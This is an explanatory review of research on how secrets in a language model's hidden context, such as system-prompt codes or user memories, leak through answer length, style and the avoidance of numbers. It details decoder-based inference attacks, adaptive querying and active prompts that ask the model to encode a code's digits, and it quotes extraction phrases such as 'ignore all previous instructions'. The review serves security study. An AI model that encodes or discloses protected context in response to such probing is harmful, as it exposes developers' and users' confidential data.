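# How the length, formatting and style of a language model's output can reveal its hidden context

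## How a hidden context can show in text that never states it

A large language model writes by continuing text, and that text usually includes material that the reader of the answer cannot see. This material is the model's hidden context. For example, a company that runs a customer-service chatbot puts its own instructions before the customer's first message, and a personal assistant has notes about its owner in its input while it writes an email to somebody else. The secret is the part of the hidden context that an observer would like to learn.

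A model can refuse every request to reveal its hidden context and still give ordinary answers that differ according to what that context contains. The answers may run slightly longer or drift towards certain subjects. An observer who has learned which differences go with which contexts can then infer the context from the answers. Most work on keeping such text confidential concerns disclosure, where somebody talks the model into printing its instructions or the model prints a password by mistake. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) directly measured leakage through ordinary answers, mainly with secret numbers and stored memories, and *Can You Keep a Secret?* (Holtzman and West, 2026) did so with secret words and short stories.

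### The context window, the system prompt and stored memories

Models read and write in tokens, units of text about the size of a short word or a piece of one. The context window is all the text that a model can draw on while it generates an answer. According to *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, the window includes every message, document and image, tool results, the model's intermediate reasoning, and the answer itself. Anthropic's current models have windows of up to a million tokens. The model receives all of this as one stream. Labels mark which text came from the developer and which from the user, but Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) stress in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* that these labels are conventions and do not separate the texts inside the model.

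The system prompt is the developer's standing instruction to the model. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, has the model assume by default that the user may not be able to see this prompt. One of its examples is an airline's chatbot instructed not to discuss current weather conditions even if a customer asks. A customer who never sees that instruction could probably guess it after two or three questions about the weather. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes security guidance, makes the same point more generally. Its *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* warns developers that system prompts sometimes contain database credentials or internal rules such as transaction limits. It adds, without offering measurements, that people who use an application and watch its answers will almost certainly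 work out many of its restrictions even if they never see the wording.

Stored memories are details about a user that a product keeps between conversations. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, they can come from past chats, saved notes, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail. The product selects the memories that seem relevant to a response, so a particular memory may be absent from the context window and therefore unable to leak through that answer. Memories that are present are meant to influence the response. In OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, a user who once mentioned liking Thai food later asks what to have for lunch, and the model may take that remark into account. This is harmless while the user is the only reader, but it raises a confidentiality concern when the assistant writes to other people on the user's behalf. OpenAI lists sources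 under personalised answers, but cautions that they "may not show every factor that shaped a response".

Every token of an answer can depend on all of this because of how the model generates text. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given everything in the window so far. The software draws one token and appends it, and the model computes again. The probability of a whole answer $r$ to a prompt $p$ under a hidden context $c$ is therefore a product over its tokens:

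$$P(r \mid p, c) = \prod_t P(r_t \mid p, c, r_1, \dots, r_{t-1})$$

A language model conditions the probability of every token it writes on the hidden context. An early difference in the output also affects the text that follows. For example, an answer that happens to open with a heading tends to include more headings.

The same procedure determines the length of an answer. An answer ends when the model draws a special end marker, whose probability depends on the window like that of any other token. In a toy model where the marker has the same probability at every step, answers average 40 tokens if that probability is 2.5% and about 55 if it is 1.8%. A difference of less than one percentage point, too small to notice in any single sentence, therefore makes the average answer more than a third longer.

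A particular secret may not affect a model's output. It leaks when, for at least some prompts, its value changes the probabilities of the possible answers. A model with a passcode in its system prompt will presumably name Paris as the capital of France whatever the passcode is, so that answer reveals nothing about the passcode.

### From echo to side channel

Suppose a system prompt contains the secret digit 7 and a confidentiality instruction, a sentence that tells the model to protect the digit. A user then asks for something unrelated, such as a bedtime story. The digit can show in the output in four ways, ranging from purely content to purely form.

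1. The model writes "7".
2. It writes "seven", or "the number after six".
3. It chooses subjects that people associate with seven, such as dwarfs, or the days of the week.
4. Its answers merely run longer than they would if the secret were 3.

If the secret is the digit 7, an output that includes "7" or "the number after six" is an echo, meaning that it states the secret, whether word for word, in part or in another notation. A side channel is any property of the output that depends on the secret without stating it, such as longer answers. No sentence in a long answer gives the digit away. The leak is the difference between the answers the model tends to give when the digit is 7 and those it tends to give when it is 3, so an observer who has only one answer and nothing to compare it with can't detect it.

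Thematic leakage is subject matter that points to a secret without naming it. No sharp line separates it from stating the secret. If the secret is the number seven, "the number after six" states it, and "the day on which God rested" very nearly does. A story about a girl who keeps house for some dwarfs leaves the reader to supply the number. A story set in a forest for no obvious reason might be connected with the secret only statistically, across many such stories.

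Holtzman and West found real cases at several points along this slope. They gave models a secret word and an instruction not to reveal it, and then asked for a story. The word itself never appeared in any story. But a model with the secret "violin" described "a stringed instrument, slender and elegant", which is close to a dictionary definition, and a model with the secret "lighthouse" wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. Their explanation is that a story forces a writer to make many choices that the request leaves open: the setting, the hero's name, the next conflict. Each choice can carry a little of the secret. They also argue that current models are not very good at being random, so there is not much noise to cover the trace. (This is an interpretation of their results. They did not look inside the models to confirm it.)

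Where one draws the line matters because the usual safeguards catch only the more explicit leaks. A search for the character "7" catches a verbatim echo. A human reviewer, or a second model acting as judge, can also catch a paraphrase and perhaps an allusion such as a mention of seven dwarfs. Fairoze and colleagues call such judges linguistic because they look for the secret in what the text expresses and conclude that nothing leaked if they don't find it there. Neither method can detect that answers have become longer.

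Confidentiality instructions have the same gap. The most elaborate of the five that Fairoze and colleagues tested forbids the model to output the protected value in whole or in part, paraphrase it, encode it, or confirm guesses about it. A model could follow all of these rules and still write longer answers under one value than under another. A rule against this would also be hard to write, because the developer does not know in advance which property of the output will vary. Fairoze and colleagues list response length, formatting, style and token-level patterns as candidates, and find that the most informative one differs from model to model.

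Digits in the output are not always copied from the hidden context. A recipe may contain a 7 because the cake needs 7 minutes. A model that is hiding a 7 may also write that digit less often than it otherwise would, which Fairoze and colleagues call suppression. The digit's absence is then a clue, which makes this a side channel even though it consists entirely of digits.

### The predicate inference game

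Measuring a side channel requires specifying what the observer sees and what counts as success. Fairoze and colleagues do this with a game between a challenger and an observer. The observer tries to answer a yes-or-no question about the hidden context, called a predicate, such as whether it includes a note that the user is pregnant. The challenger first picks a model and a context. In each of $k$ rounds, the observer chooses a prompt from an allowed set, and the challenger returns one answer that the model generated with the hidden context in its window. After the last round, the observer guesses yes or no and wins if the guess is right.

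The same approach works for secrets with more than two possible values, because $\lceil \log_2 m \rceil$ yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one of $m$ values. A digit, for example, takes at most four questions. The experiments with numbers instead use direct guesses of each digit.

The observer's advantage comes from preparation. Before the game starts, it opens an ordinary account with the company that provides the model, writes a system prompt with a secret of its own choosing, and collects answers. Then it does the same with the next value. Since the observer planted each secret, it knows which answers belong to which value, and from them it can estimate $P(r \mid p, s)$, the probability of answer $r$ to prompt $p$ when the secret is $s$. During the game it sees $k$ answers from a deployment whose secret it does not know. For every candidate value it multiplies the estimated probabilities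 of the answers it has seen,

$$L(s) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} P(r_i \mid p_i, s)$$

and it names the candidate with the largest product. If long answers have been typical of 7, and the deployment keeps giving long answers, the product for 7 pulls ahead.

Hardly any paragraph occurs twice, so an observer can't find the probabilities of whole paragraphs by counting them. The observer can instead make the estimate with a decoder, which is a classifier trained to guess the secret from the output. Another option is to reduce each answer to a few countable features, such as its length, and estimate how those are distributed.

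The paper describes the likelihood rule as the optimal strategy, which is true if the estimates are accurate, the candidates are equally likely beforehand, and the secret is the only unknown in the context. The rule needn't be optimal for a predicate such as the note about a pregnancy. Contexts that include the note also differ in their other contents, which all $k$ answers share, and the product doesn't account for this. The problem does not arise for one digit in a fixed system prompt.

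The observer must know, or be able to guess, which model it faces. It must also know what kind of secret it is looking for and, if the secret is a number, how many digits it has, because the decoder produces a fixed number of digits. It does not need the exact wording of the system prompt. It reads only the finished text, without the probabilities the model computed, so the measured leakage is a lower bound on what somebody with access to the model's internals could extract. (An eavesdropper on encrypted traffic sees less, only the size and timing of the packets.) The observer sends its preparatory questions to the public service, where only the provider can see them, and a single round of preparation works against every deployment of the same model.

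Fairoze and colleagues add the condition that the deployment must single out the protected value, as an instruction that names a particular code does. A general request to be discreet doesn't identify a specific value for the model to suppress. This condition seems to apply to their number experiments and not to the game in general, since Holtzman and West also detected secret words when their prompt didn't ask for secrecy.

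The game also allows an active observer, who asks the model to encode the hidden information in its output. *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (2025) gives the example of asking the model to output 0 if the first digit of the code is even and 1 if it is odd. Success with such a request is evidence that a model follows instructions it should refuse, but not evidence about what its ordinary answers reveal. Fairoze and colleagues therefore base their claims about ordinary answers only on the passive experiments.

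### Measures of leakage

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of secrets that the decoder gets right, compared with chance, the share that someone would get right without seeing the output. Chance is 10% for one uniformly random digit, 1% for getting both of two such digits right, and 50% for deciding which of two stories came from a given secret word. With only two candidates, an accuracy reliably below chance is also a leak, because an observer can reverse the guesses of a decoder that is right 30% of the time and be right 70% of the time.

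Accuracy is misleading when the answer to a yes-or-no question is nearly always no. If one profile in ten contains a certain memory, a decoder that always guesses "absent" is right 90% of the time but never detects the memory. Comparing the decoder's true-positive and false-positive rates avoids this problem. The true-positive rate is the share of profiles with the memory that the decoder flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of profiles without it that the decoder flags. The first rate minus the second is 0 for any decoder that ignores the output, including one that always guesses "absent", and 1 for a perfect decoder.

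This difference depends on how much evidence the decoder needs to flag a profile. The AUC (area under the curve) does not require choosing that threshold. It is the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen true case than to a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking.

Mutual information puts secrets of different sizes on one scale. Write $H(S)$ for the observer's uncertainty about the secret $S$ before it sees anything, in bits, and $H(S \mid R)$ for the average uncertainty that remains after it has seen the answers $R$. The mutual information is the reduction:

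$$I(S;R) = H(S) - H(S \mid R)$$

A uniformly random digit has an entropy of $\log_2 10$, or about 3.32 bits. The mutual information between the digit and the answers ranges from 0, if the answers do not depend on the digit, to 3.32 bits, if they determine it completely.

Computing this quantity directly would require the true probabilities of all possible answers, which nobody has. But a decoder's error rate yields a floor under it, by a result known as Fano's inequality. Let the secret have $m$ equally likely values and let the decoder be wrong with probability $e$. How much more would the observer need to hear, after the guess, to be certain of the secret? It would need to hear whether the guess was right, which takes at most $H(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$ bits on average. In the fraction $e$ of cases where the guess was wrong, it would also need to hear which of the other $m-1$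 values is the true one, which takes at most $\log_2(m-1)$ bits. The remaining uncertainty cannot exceed the sum of these, and so

$$I(S;R) \geq \log_2 m - H(e) - e\log_2(m-1)$$

If a decoder recovers the digit 60% of the time, $e$ is 0.4 and the floor is 3.32 − 0.97 − 1.27 ≈ 1.08 bits, about a third of the secret's 3.32 bits. If the decoder does no better than chance, $e$ is 0.9 and the floor is exactly 0.

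If a decoder succeeds, its measured error rate sets a minimum for how much information the answers carry about the hidden context, provided that the rate is not a fluke of a small test. A decoder's failure proves very little, because a better one might succeed on the same answers.

*Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) treats the model as a noisy channel and measures how many bits of information a single answer leaks. When the model generates its answers independently, $k$ answers leak at most $k$ times as much as one. If each answer to some prompt leaks a tenth of a bit about a random digit, an observer needs at least 11 answers to guess the digit correctly 60% of the time. Low leakage per answer therefore protects a secret only if the observer cannot collect many answers.

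### An invented example with two answer lengths

In an example with invented numbers, a deployment holds one of two equally likely secrets, A or B. The model's answers to a certain question average 40 tokens under A and 55 under B. In both cases the lengths follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and nothing else in the answers depends on the secret.

The observer has learned the two averages from the public model. Its best rule is to guess B for any answer longer than the midpoint, 47.5 tokens. Each average is 7.5 tokens from the midpoint, or three quarters of a standard deviation, and about 77% of a bell curve's area lies on the same side of such a line as its average. So the observer guesses correctly about 77% of the time from a single answer.

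If the observer asks the same question four times and applies the same threshold to the mean length, it is right about 93% of the time. Averaging four independent answers halves the standard deviation from 10 to 5, so the threshold is now 1.5 standard deviations from either average.

| | One answer | Mean of four answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (chance 50%) | 77% | 93% |
| True-positive rate minus false-positive rate | 0.55 | 0.87 |
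| AUC | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Fano's floor on the mutual information, out of 1 bit | 0.23 | 0.65 |

The observer's task would be harder in most real settings than in this calculation. Length depends far more on the question than on any hidden context, so an observer who cannot choose the questions has to detect the same 15-token gap amid much more variation. If the standard deviation is 30 tokens instead of 10, accuracy on one answer falls to about 60%, and getting back to 93% takes 36 answers instead of four.

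## Digits kept secret while the model writes lists of numbers

Fairoze and colleagues found the strongest leaks in ordinary answers when they asked models for random numbers. They gave eight commercial models a secret number and told them to keep it confidential. They then sent harmless requests, such as one for 20 random two-digit numbers, and trained decoders to infer the secret from the replies. For two of the models, the best decoder recovered every two-digit secret in the test.

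### The models, the requests and the decoders

The models were Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from Google, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 nano from OpenAI, and Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast from xAI. The researchers collected the answers in April 2026 at a temperature of 1.0, at which the software draws each token with the probability the model computed for it.

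The system prompt assigned the model a uniformly random code of one, two, four or eight digits. It forbade the model to reveal the code, hint at it or encode it, and asked for normal, helpful answers to everything else. The user's request came from one of 18 templates:

- Six ask for many numbers, usually of the same length as the secret: a list of 20, a grid of 30, a table of invented records.
- Five ask for random digits or numbers without reference to that length.
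- Five ask for text that contains numbers, such as a recipe or a basketball box score.
- Two are short conversations in which a greeting comes before the request.

For each model and each secret length, the researchers drew 1,000 secrets and collected ten answers to every template under every secret.

None of the models revealed its code in a total of 160 direct requests. Each model received five different requests under each of four secrets, including an order to ignore all previous instructions and a request to repeat the whole system prompt. Some models acknowledged having confidential instructions, and others denied having a code. The secrets were only one or two digits long, and 20 attempts per model is a small sample. A model that reveals its code once in 30 attempts would have had an even chance of passing.

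Most of the decoders were copies of Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small open language model, which the researchers fine-tuned to read an answer and assign a probability to each possible value of each digit. A much simpler decoder only counted how often each digit occurred. The most elaborate one, which the paper calls adaptive, queried the deployment again after every guess. For example, after guessing that a four-digit code began with 7, it requested a hundred random four-digit numbers beginning with 7 and used them to guess the second digit.

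As a control, the researchers retrained the same decoders with the secrets shuffled among the answers. These decoders did at most two percentage points better than chance, so the success of the real ones doesn't come from the training procedure. Preparing to decode a two-digit secret is cheap. A decoder stops improving after 4,000 queries, which cost about $54 for Opus 4.6 and $209 for Gemini 3.1 Pro at August 2026 list prices. The adaptive decoder for four digits needs 200,000 queries, which cost about $5,000 for Opus.

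### How much the decoders recovered

When the secret was one digit, the decoders recovered it every time from six of the eight models, in 99% of tests from Grok 4.1 Fast, and in 37% from GPT-5.4 nano. Chance is 10%. At two digits, they recovered the full secret every time from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. At four digits, where a random guess is right once in 10,000 attempts, they recovered the full secret in 82% of tests from Opus and 44% from Gemini 3.1 Pro. At eight digits, the best result was 41% of the individual digits, from Gemini 3.1 Pro.

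The adaptive decoder accounts for much of the result on Opus, where fixed requests recovered only 44% of the four-digit secrets. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, it did worse than fixed requests (23% against 44%), so narrowing the request step by step does not always help.

The paper classes two models as resistant, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast. Both leaked far less than the others at two digits, and neither exceeded chance at four or more. Grok 4.1 Fast is hard to classify, however, because the paper also reports that decoders recovered the first digit of an eight-digit secret more than 30% of the time, well above chance, for every model except GPT-5.4 nano. First digits generally leak most, and the decoders recovered the first of eight digits from Gemini 3.1 Pro every time.

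All of these figures are best cases, taken from whichever template, decoder and number of answers gave the highest score for each model and secret length. Requests for many numbers of the right length scored by far the highest. No model revealed anything detectable about a two-digit secret in response to the open-ended requests, such as those for recipes and box scores, or in the two conversations.

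In a later test on two-digit secrets, the researchers used one fixed decoder per model and scored it on ten held-out secrets. The two sets of per-digit accuracies, where chance is 10%, are far apart:

| Model | Best case | One fixed decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.5% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.5% | 11% |

Part of the gap arises because every two-digit value in the best-case tests had also appeared in training. Fairoze and colleagues defend this overlap by arguing that an observer can prepare for every possible value, which seems fair when there are only 100. This overlap can't explain the four-digit result, because the adaptive decoder never trained on the values in its test. But for two digits, Sonnet 4.6 leaks the secret almost completely according to one column of results and hardly at all according to another.

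The highest of many scores may also be high by chance. A decoder that guesses at random gets 10% of digits right on average, but on 100 test secrets it will score at least 19% about once in 200 tries. With 18 templates, several decoders and different numbers of answers to choose from, there may well have been that many tries. GPT-5.4 nano's best score on the first digit of an eight-digit secret was 19%, so it could be due to chance, though chance can't explain the 100% scores.

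The paper also measures how many bits of uncertainty about the secret remain after the decoder has read the answers, and calls this channel entropy. For two random digits, the uncertainty starts at 6.64 bits. In the best cases, 0.54 bits remained for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2.06 for Opus, 5.21 for Grok 4 and 6.62 for GPT-5.4 nano. A decoder named all of Opus's secrets correctly, but its figure isn't zero because the measure also depends on how much probability the decoder gives the correct digits. A decoder that gives each correct digit about half of the probability can rank it first every time and still leave about 2 bits.

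### Suppression and the missing number

Fairoze and colleagues propose that the models leak because they avoid the number they must protect. They measure this suppression as

$$\text{suppression} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{secret})}{P_{\text{uniform}}}$$

where $P(\text{secret})$ is the share of the protected value among all numbers of that length that the model writes, and $P_{\text{uniform}}$ is the share it would have if every value were equally common, $10^{-N}$ for $N$ digits. For a two-digit secret, a model that writes the protected value once in every 100 numbers scores 0. A model that writes it once in 400 scores 0.75, and a model that never writes it scores 1. (A negative score would mean that the model writes its secret more often than chance, which is an echo.)

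In an idealised example, a model with the secret 42 draws two-digit numbers uniformly from the 100 values between 00 and 99, except that it never writes 42. The observer asks for 25 lists of 20 numbers and gets 500 numbers in all. Under a different secret, 42 would be missing from all 500 with a probability of only

$$0.99^{500} \approx 0.007$$

or about 0.7%. The absence of 42 is therefore strong evidence that 42 is the secret.

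A value's absence doesn't yet prove that it is the secret, because any of the other 99 values could also be missing by chance. On average, about 0.6 of them will be. An observer who picks at random among the missing values is right about three times in four. After 1,000 numbers, chance gaps are so rare that the observer is right more than 99% of the time.

Real models choose numbers much less evenly than this. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, computed the exact probabilities that open models assign to each integer when asked for a random one. In all 15 pairs he could compare, the instruction-trained version was further from uniform than the version before that training. The instruction-trained versions almost never chose multiples of ten. If a list has no 40 in it, the model may be hiding 40 or may just be avoiding round numbers as usual, and only an observer who has studied that model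 can tell which. This is why a trained decoder does better than a rule that looks for gaps.

A strong preference for certain numbers can also make a hidden value easier to detect. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, for a random integer from 1 to 100, and it answered 42 in 78% of calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52% of calls. The ban therefore made 37 more common as well as 42 less common, and a decoder could learn both changes. However, each of these calls produced only one number. When the model wrote a whole list of examples in one call, on tasks with at most five options, the list stayed close to the distribution the researchers had requested. The lists in the experiment by Fairoze and colleagues may therefore be closer to the idealised example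 than the single-number results suggest.

A missing number doesn't identify a long secret, because any particular eight-digit number is absent from practically every list, whether or not it is the secret. If suppression explains how long secrets leak, the model must also avoid parts of the secret, for example by writing fewer numbers that start with the same digits. That would fit the finding that first digits are vulnerable, but the formula can't confirm it because it counts only complete values.

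Studies of forbidden words, though not of secret numbers, make it plausible that an instruction to avoid something leaves such a mark. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) reports that "do not say X" sharply lowers the probability of X when the instruction works, but raises it in 27% of failures. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) finds that a concept a model is told to suppress can still be read from its internal states, less clearly than one it may mention freely but far more clearly than one that is absent.

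### Other numbers in the same context

If avoidance causes the leak, an observer should be able to recover only the number that the model protects. Fairoze and colleagues tested this by adding other numbers to the hidden context. The context either assigned the secret code in an explicit sentence or listed it as one line in a memory file about the user. The surrounding text contained either three other numbers of the same length or a biography with six numbers of various lengths.

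For two-digit secrets, the decoders' guesses matched the other numbers at about the chance rate of 1%. With an explicit code and three other numbers, the guesses matched the protected number in 54% of tests for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 49% for GPT-5.4, 38% for Opus 4.6 and 26% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Counts of what the models wrote support the explanation more directly. Opus wrote the protected number 2 to 11 times less often than the other numbers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro never wrote it.

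The paper's main text overstates this pattern by saying it holds in all four arrangements. When the secret was a line in a memory file, surrounded by the biography, the decoders still recovered 60% of the secrets from Gemini 3.1 Pro. But they recovered only about 1% from GPT-5.4 and 0.3% from Flash-Lite, no better than guessing, and the 3% for Opus was within its margin of variation. This arrangement is probably the most similar of the four to a real personal assistant.

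The researchers repeated the test for four-digit secrets on Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro with a much larger sample. In the memory file with the biography, they recovered 0.3% of secrets from Opus and 1.2% from Gemini. Both rates are above the 0.01% expected by chance, so the leak is real, but they are far below the 82% in the best case.

### Suppression and leakage across the eight models

Models that suppress more should also leak more. Across all eight models, suppression and leakage have a rank correlation of 0.95, which means the two measures put the models in almost the same order. According to an exact test, which accounts for the small number of models, a correlation this strong would occur by chance about 0.1% of the time if the measures were unrelated.

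The correlation mostly reflects the gap between models that leak and models that don't. Among the three leaky models that the researchers compared separately, it falls to 0.50. With only three models, two adjacent ranks being swapped produces that value, so it is no evidence of a relationship. Opus 4.6 suppresses its secret slightly less than GPT-5.4 (0.63 against 0.69) but leaks more, leaving 4.18 bits of uncertainty against 5.54. Suppression may well separate leaky models from resistant ones, but something else, perhaps how varied a model's numbers normally are, must also affect how much a leaky model reveals.

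### Stronger instructions can leak more

The third prediction is that a more forceful confidentiality instruction makes the secret easier to recover, because the model avoids the number more strictly. A developer would expect the opposite. The researchers wrote five versions of the instruction. The mildest is a memory file with a general note that its contents are confidential, another is a single line asking the model to keep the number private, and the most forceful is a long formal policy with numbered obligations. They trained each decoder only on answers given under the default instruction, then applied it to answers given under all five.

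The table gives per-digit accuracy for two-digit secrets, with chance at 10%:

| Model | Memory file | One line | Default | Secret placed last | Long policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4% | 5% | 43% | 47% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8% | 17% | 42% | 49% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66% | 69% | 70% | 71% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 7% | 24% | 23% | 14% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3% | 1% | 11% | 11% | 26% |
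| GPT-5.4 nano | 4% | 5% | 5% | 6% | 6% |

Opus 4.6's leakage rises from 5.4% under the single line to 64.3% under the long policy, and GPT-5.4 shows the same pattern. Gemini 3.1 Pro leaks about equally under every version. Fairoze and colleagues' explanation is that it suppresses the secret digit almost completely, no matter how casual the instruction is.

The figures on the left may also be low because the decoder had only seen answers under the default instruction, and the signs of the secret change under a different one. This doesn't explain the results on the right, where the decoders for Opus and GPT-5.4 did much better under the long policy than under the instruction they had trained on. A mismatch between training and test should make a decoder do worse. The researchers also counted the numbers directly, without a decoder, and found almost no suppression in Opus under the casual wordings.

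The evidence doesn't show that forcefulness is the cause. The long policy is also longer than the other versions and repeatedly mentions the "protected value", and either difference might matter. Each figure is based on ten secrets and one training run, so differences of a few points mean little. The scores below 10% could reflect which ten secrets were in the test.

Advice to soften confidentiality instructions would also be premature, since a softer instruction might make a model more willing to state the number outright. The effect seems to depend on the kind of secret, because Holtzman and West found that an instruction to hide a secret word reduced its leakage into stories in three of five models.

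### Training and capability

Fairoze and colleagues also followed OLMo-3-32B-Think through its training, which is possible because the model is open and researchers can test its intermediate versions. The base version has only learned to continue text. Three stages of post-training follow: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

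The remaining uncertainty about a two-digit secret fell from 2.91 bits in the base model to 1.37 bits at the end of training. Supervised fine-tuning accounted for 0.98 bits of the fall and reinforcement learning for 0.52, while DPO had almost no effect.

The account predicts this rise in leakage, since post-training teaches a model to follow instructions such as "keep this private". But it explains the base model's leakage less well. Without any leak the figure would be 6.64 bits, so the base model's answers already leaked 3.73 bits, about 70% of what the finished model leaked, even though a base model has had no special training in following instructions. A base model might just as easily repeat a number from its prompt as avoid it, and the measurement in bits can't show which it did.

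Post-training might also increase leakage by making the numbers less random, so that any shift due to the secret stands out more. Jang and colleagues asked OLMo-2, an earlier model in the same series, to make choices that followed given distributions, and found that its choices moved further from those distributions at every stage of post-training. However, DPO made OLMo-2 considerably less random but had almost no effect on the leakage of OLMo-3. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because the two results come from different models.

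In the paper's abstract, the researchers conclude from results like these that more capable models leak more and that leakage is "a byproduct of capability as opposed to a patchable bug". The evidence for this is weak because the correlation they report doesn't involve leakage. They compared each model's rating on Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of answers, with the variety of digits in its output, and found that higher-rated models wrote less varied digits, with a rank correlation of −0.81.

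The researchers call the relationship fragile. Removing either Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite makes it statistically insignificant, and the ratings come from a single snapshot of the leaderboard. They treat it as suggestive, not as evidence that capability causes leakage. The OLMo result doesn't establish causation either, because post-training changes a model's obedience and variety as well as its capability.

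### Newer models

The models in this experiment are no longer their makers' newest. According to its *Migration Guides*, xAI retired Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast on 15 May 2026 and now sends requests under their old names to Grok 4.3. Anyone who repeated the test under those names would unknowingly measure a different model, so Fairoze and colleagues left both out of their later experiments. GitHub (2026) announced that its coding assistant Copilot would drop Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 1 September 2026, and suggested Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash among the replacements. Opus 4.6 remains available for checking the results, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* rules out its retirement before 5 February 2027.

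There seems to be no replication on the newer models. The closest independent work is *Context Inference Attacks Without Jailbreaks*. It reports that an observer can infer a model's hidden context from its harmless answers after preparing on a weaker substitute model, with up to 80% success on models that handle images and text. This supports the general phenomenon, but the paper doesn't repeat the experiment with numbers.

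Newer models may also leak secret digits, since models from two companies seem to leave similar traces. A decoder that Fairoze and colleagues trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro also worked on Opus 4.6, and left only slightly more uncertainty than the decoder trained on Opus itself (4.9 bits against 4.2). But two of the eight models hardly leaked at four digits or more, and a change in training could remove the leak.

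### Why lists of numbers can't show a leak without digits

Fairoze and colleagues also found that an active observer, who inserts instructions, recovers long numbers more reliably than a passive one. The observer in the list experiment is passive. The experiment shows that harmless answers can depend on a secret the model refuses to state, but it can't show that length, formatting or style carries any of that information.

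The decoders read the complete answer, and in the most revealing cases the answer consists almost entirely of numbers. Deleting the digits from a list of 20 numbers leaves only 20 line breaks, so whatever a decoder learned from such a list probably came from which digits appeared and which didn't. The decoders' accuracy doesn't show whether a model tends to include its secret or leave it out, because either habit would make the secret equally easy to decode. Only the counts of the protected number show that Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro leave it out.

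In a separate experiment, Fairoze and colleagues tested whether anything else in the text depends on the secret. They replaced the requests for numbers with ordinary questions from real users and deleted every digit from the answers before passing them to the decoders.

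## One secret digit recovered from response length, style and sentence embeddings

In their test with ordinary questions, Fairoze and colleagues gave six models a single secret digit. A decoder that used only the length of the answers, with digits removed, identified the secret in 26% to 71% of tests, depending on the model (chance is 10%). Decoders based on writing style or on meaning also worked for some models. This is the paper's most direct evidence that the form of an answer can depend on a secret, but it comes from a short appendix that omits several details, including how many answers a decoder used for each guess.

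### The questions and the decoders

The questions came from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, so the researchers did not choose the tasks. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built WildChat by offering free access to ChatGPT between April 2023 and May 2024 to anyone who let them record the conversations. They published about a million conversations from about 200,000 internet addresses. In a sample of 1,000 that they classified, 62% opened with a request for help with writing, 14% with a request for analysis and 7% with a coding task. Most such requests presumably give a model little reason to write numbers.

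Fairoze and colleagues sampled 200 of these prompts but used only 178. A failed collection run had stored placeholder text instead of real answers to the other 22, so the researchers dropped those prompts for all six models. If the placeholder text had appeared more often under some secrets than others, the decoders could have learned that pattern, which has nothing to do with the models.

The researchers compared four decoders:

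- Digit frequency counts how often each digit from 0 to 9 occurs in the text.
- Response length uses only how long the text is.
- The style decoder uses 22 stylometric features, which are countable traits of writing. Typical examples are sentence length, punctuation rates and variety of vocabulary, but the paper doesn't list the 22.
- The embedding decoder uses sentence embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, so that texts with similar meaning, and partly with similar style, lie close together.

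They ran the last three decoders twice, first on the full answers and then on the answers with every digit character deleted. Deleting the digits stops a decoder from finding "7" in the text, although it could still find "seven". They ran the digit-frequency decoder only on the full answers because the stripped ones have no digits to count.

The test used 80 episodes that the decoders had not seen in training, although all ten possible digits had appeared there. This overlap is as fair here as it was for two-digit secrets, but it means that a decoder could succeed by remembering a profile for each digit, without learning a general rule that connects a digit to the length of an answer.

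### Results for the six models

The table shows the percentage of the 80 episodes in which each decoder identified the right digit. Scores of 17.5% or more are statistically significant when tested individually.

| Decoder | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit frequency | 28.8 | 70.0 | 16.3 | 26.3 | 18.8 | 11.3 |
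| Length | 68.8 | 57.5 | 53.8 | 52.5 | 41.3 | 22.5 |
| Length, no digits | 71.3 | 57.5 | 51.3 | 55.0 | 41.3 | 26.3 |
| Style | 33.8 | 38.8 | 33.8 | 36.3 | 12.5 | 17.5 |
| Style, no digits | 32.5 | 36.3 | 32.5 | 37.5 | 11.3 | 20.0 |
| Embedding | 86.3 | 12.5 | 62.5 | 33.8 | 10.0 | 22.5 |
| Embedding, no digits | 78.8 | 12.5 | 61.3 | 35.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |

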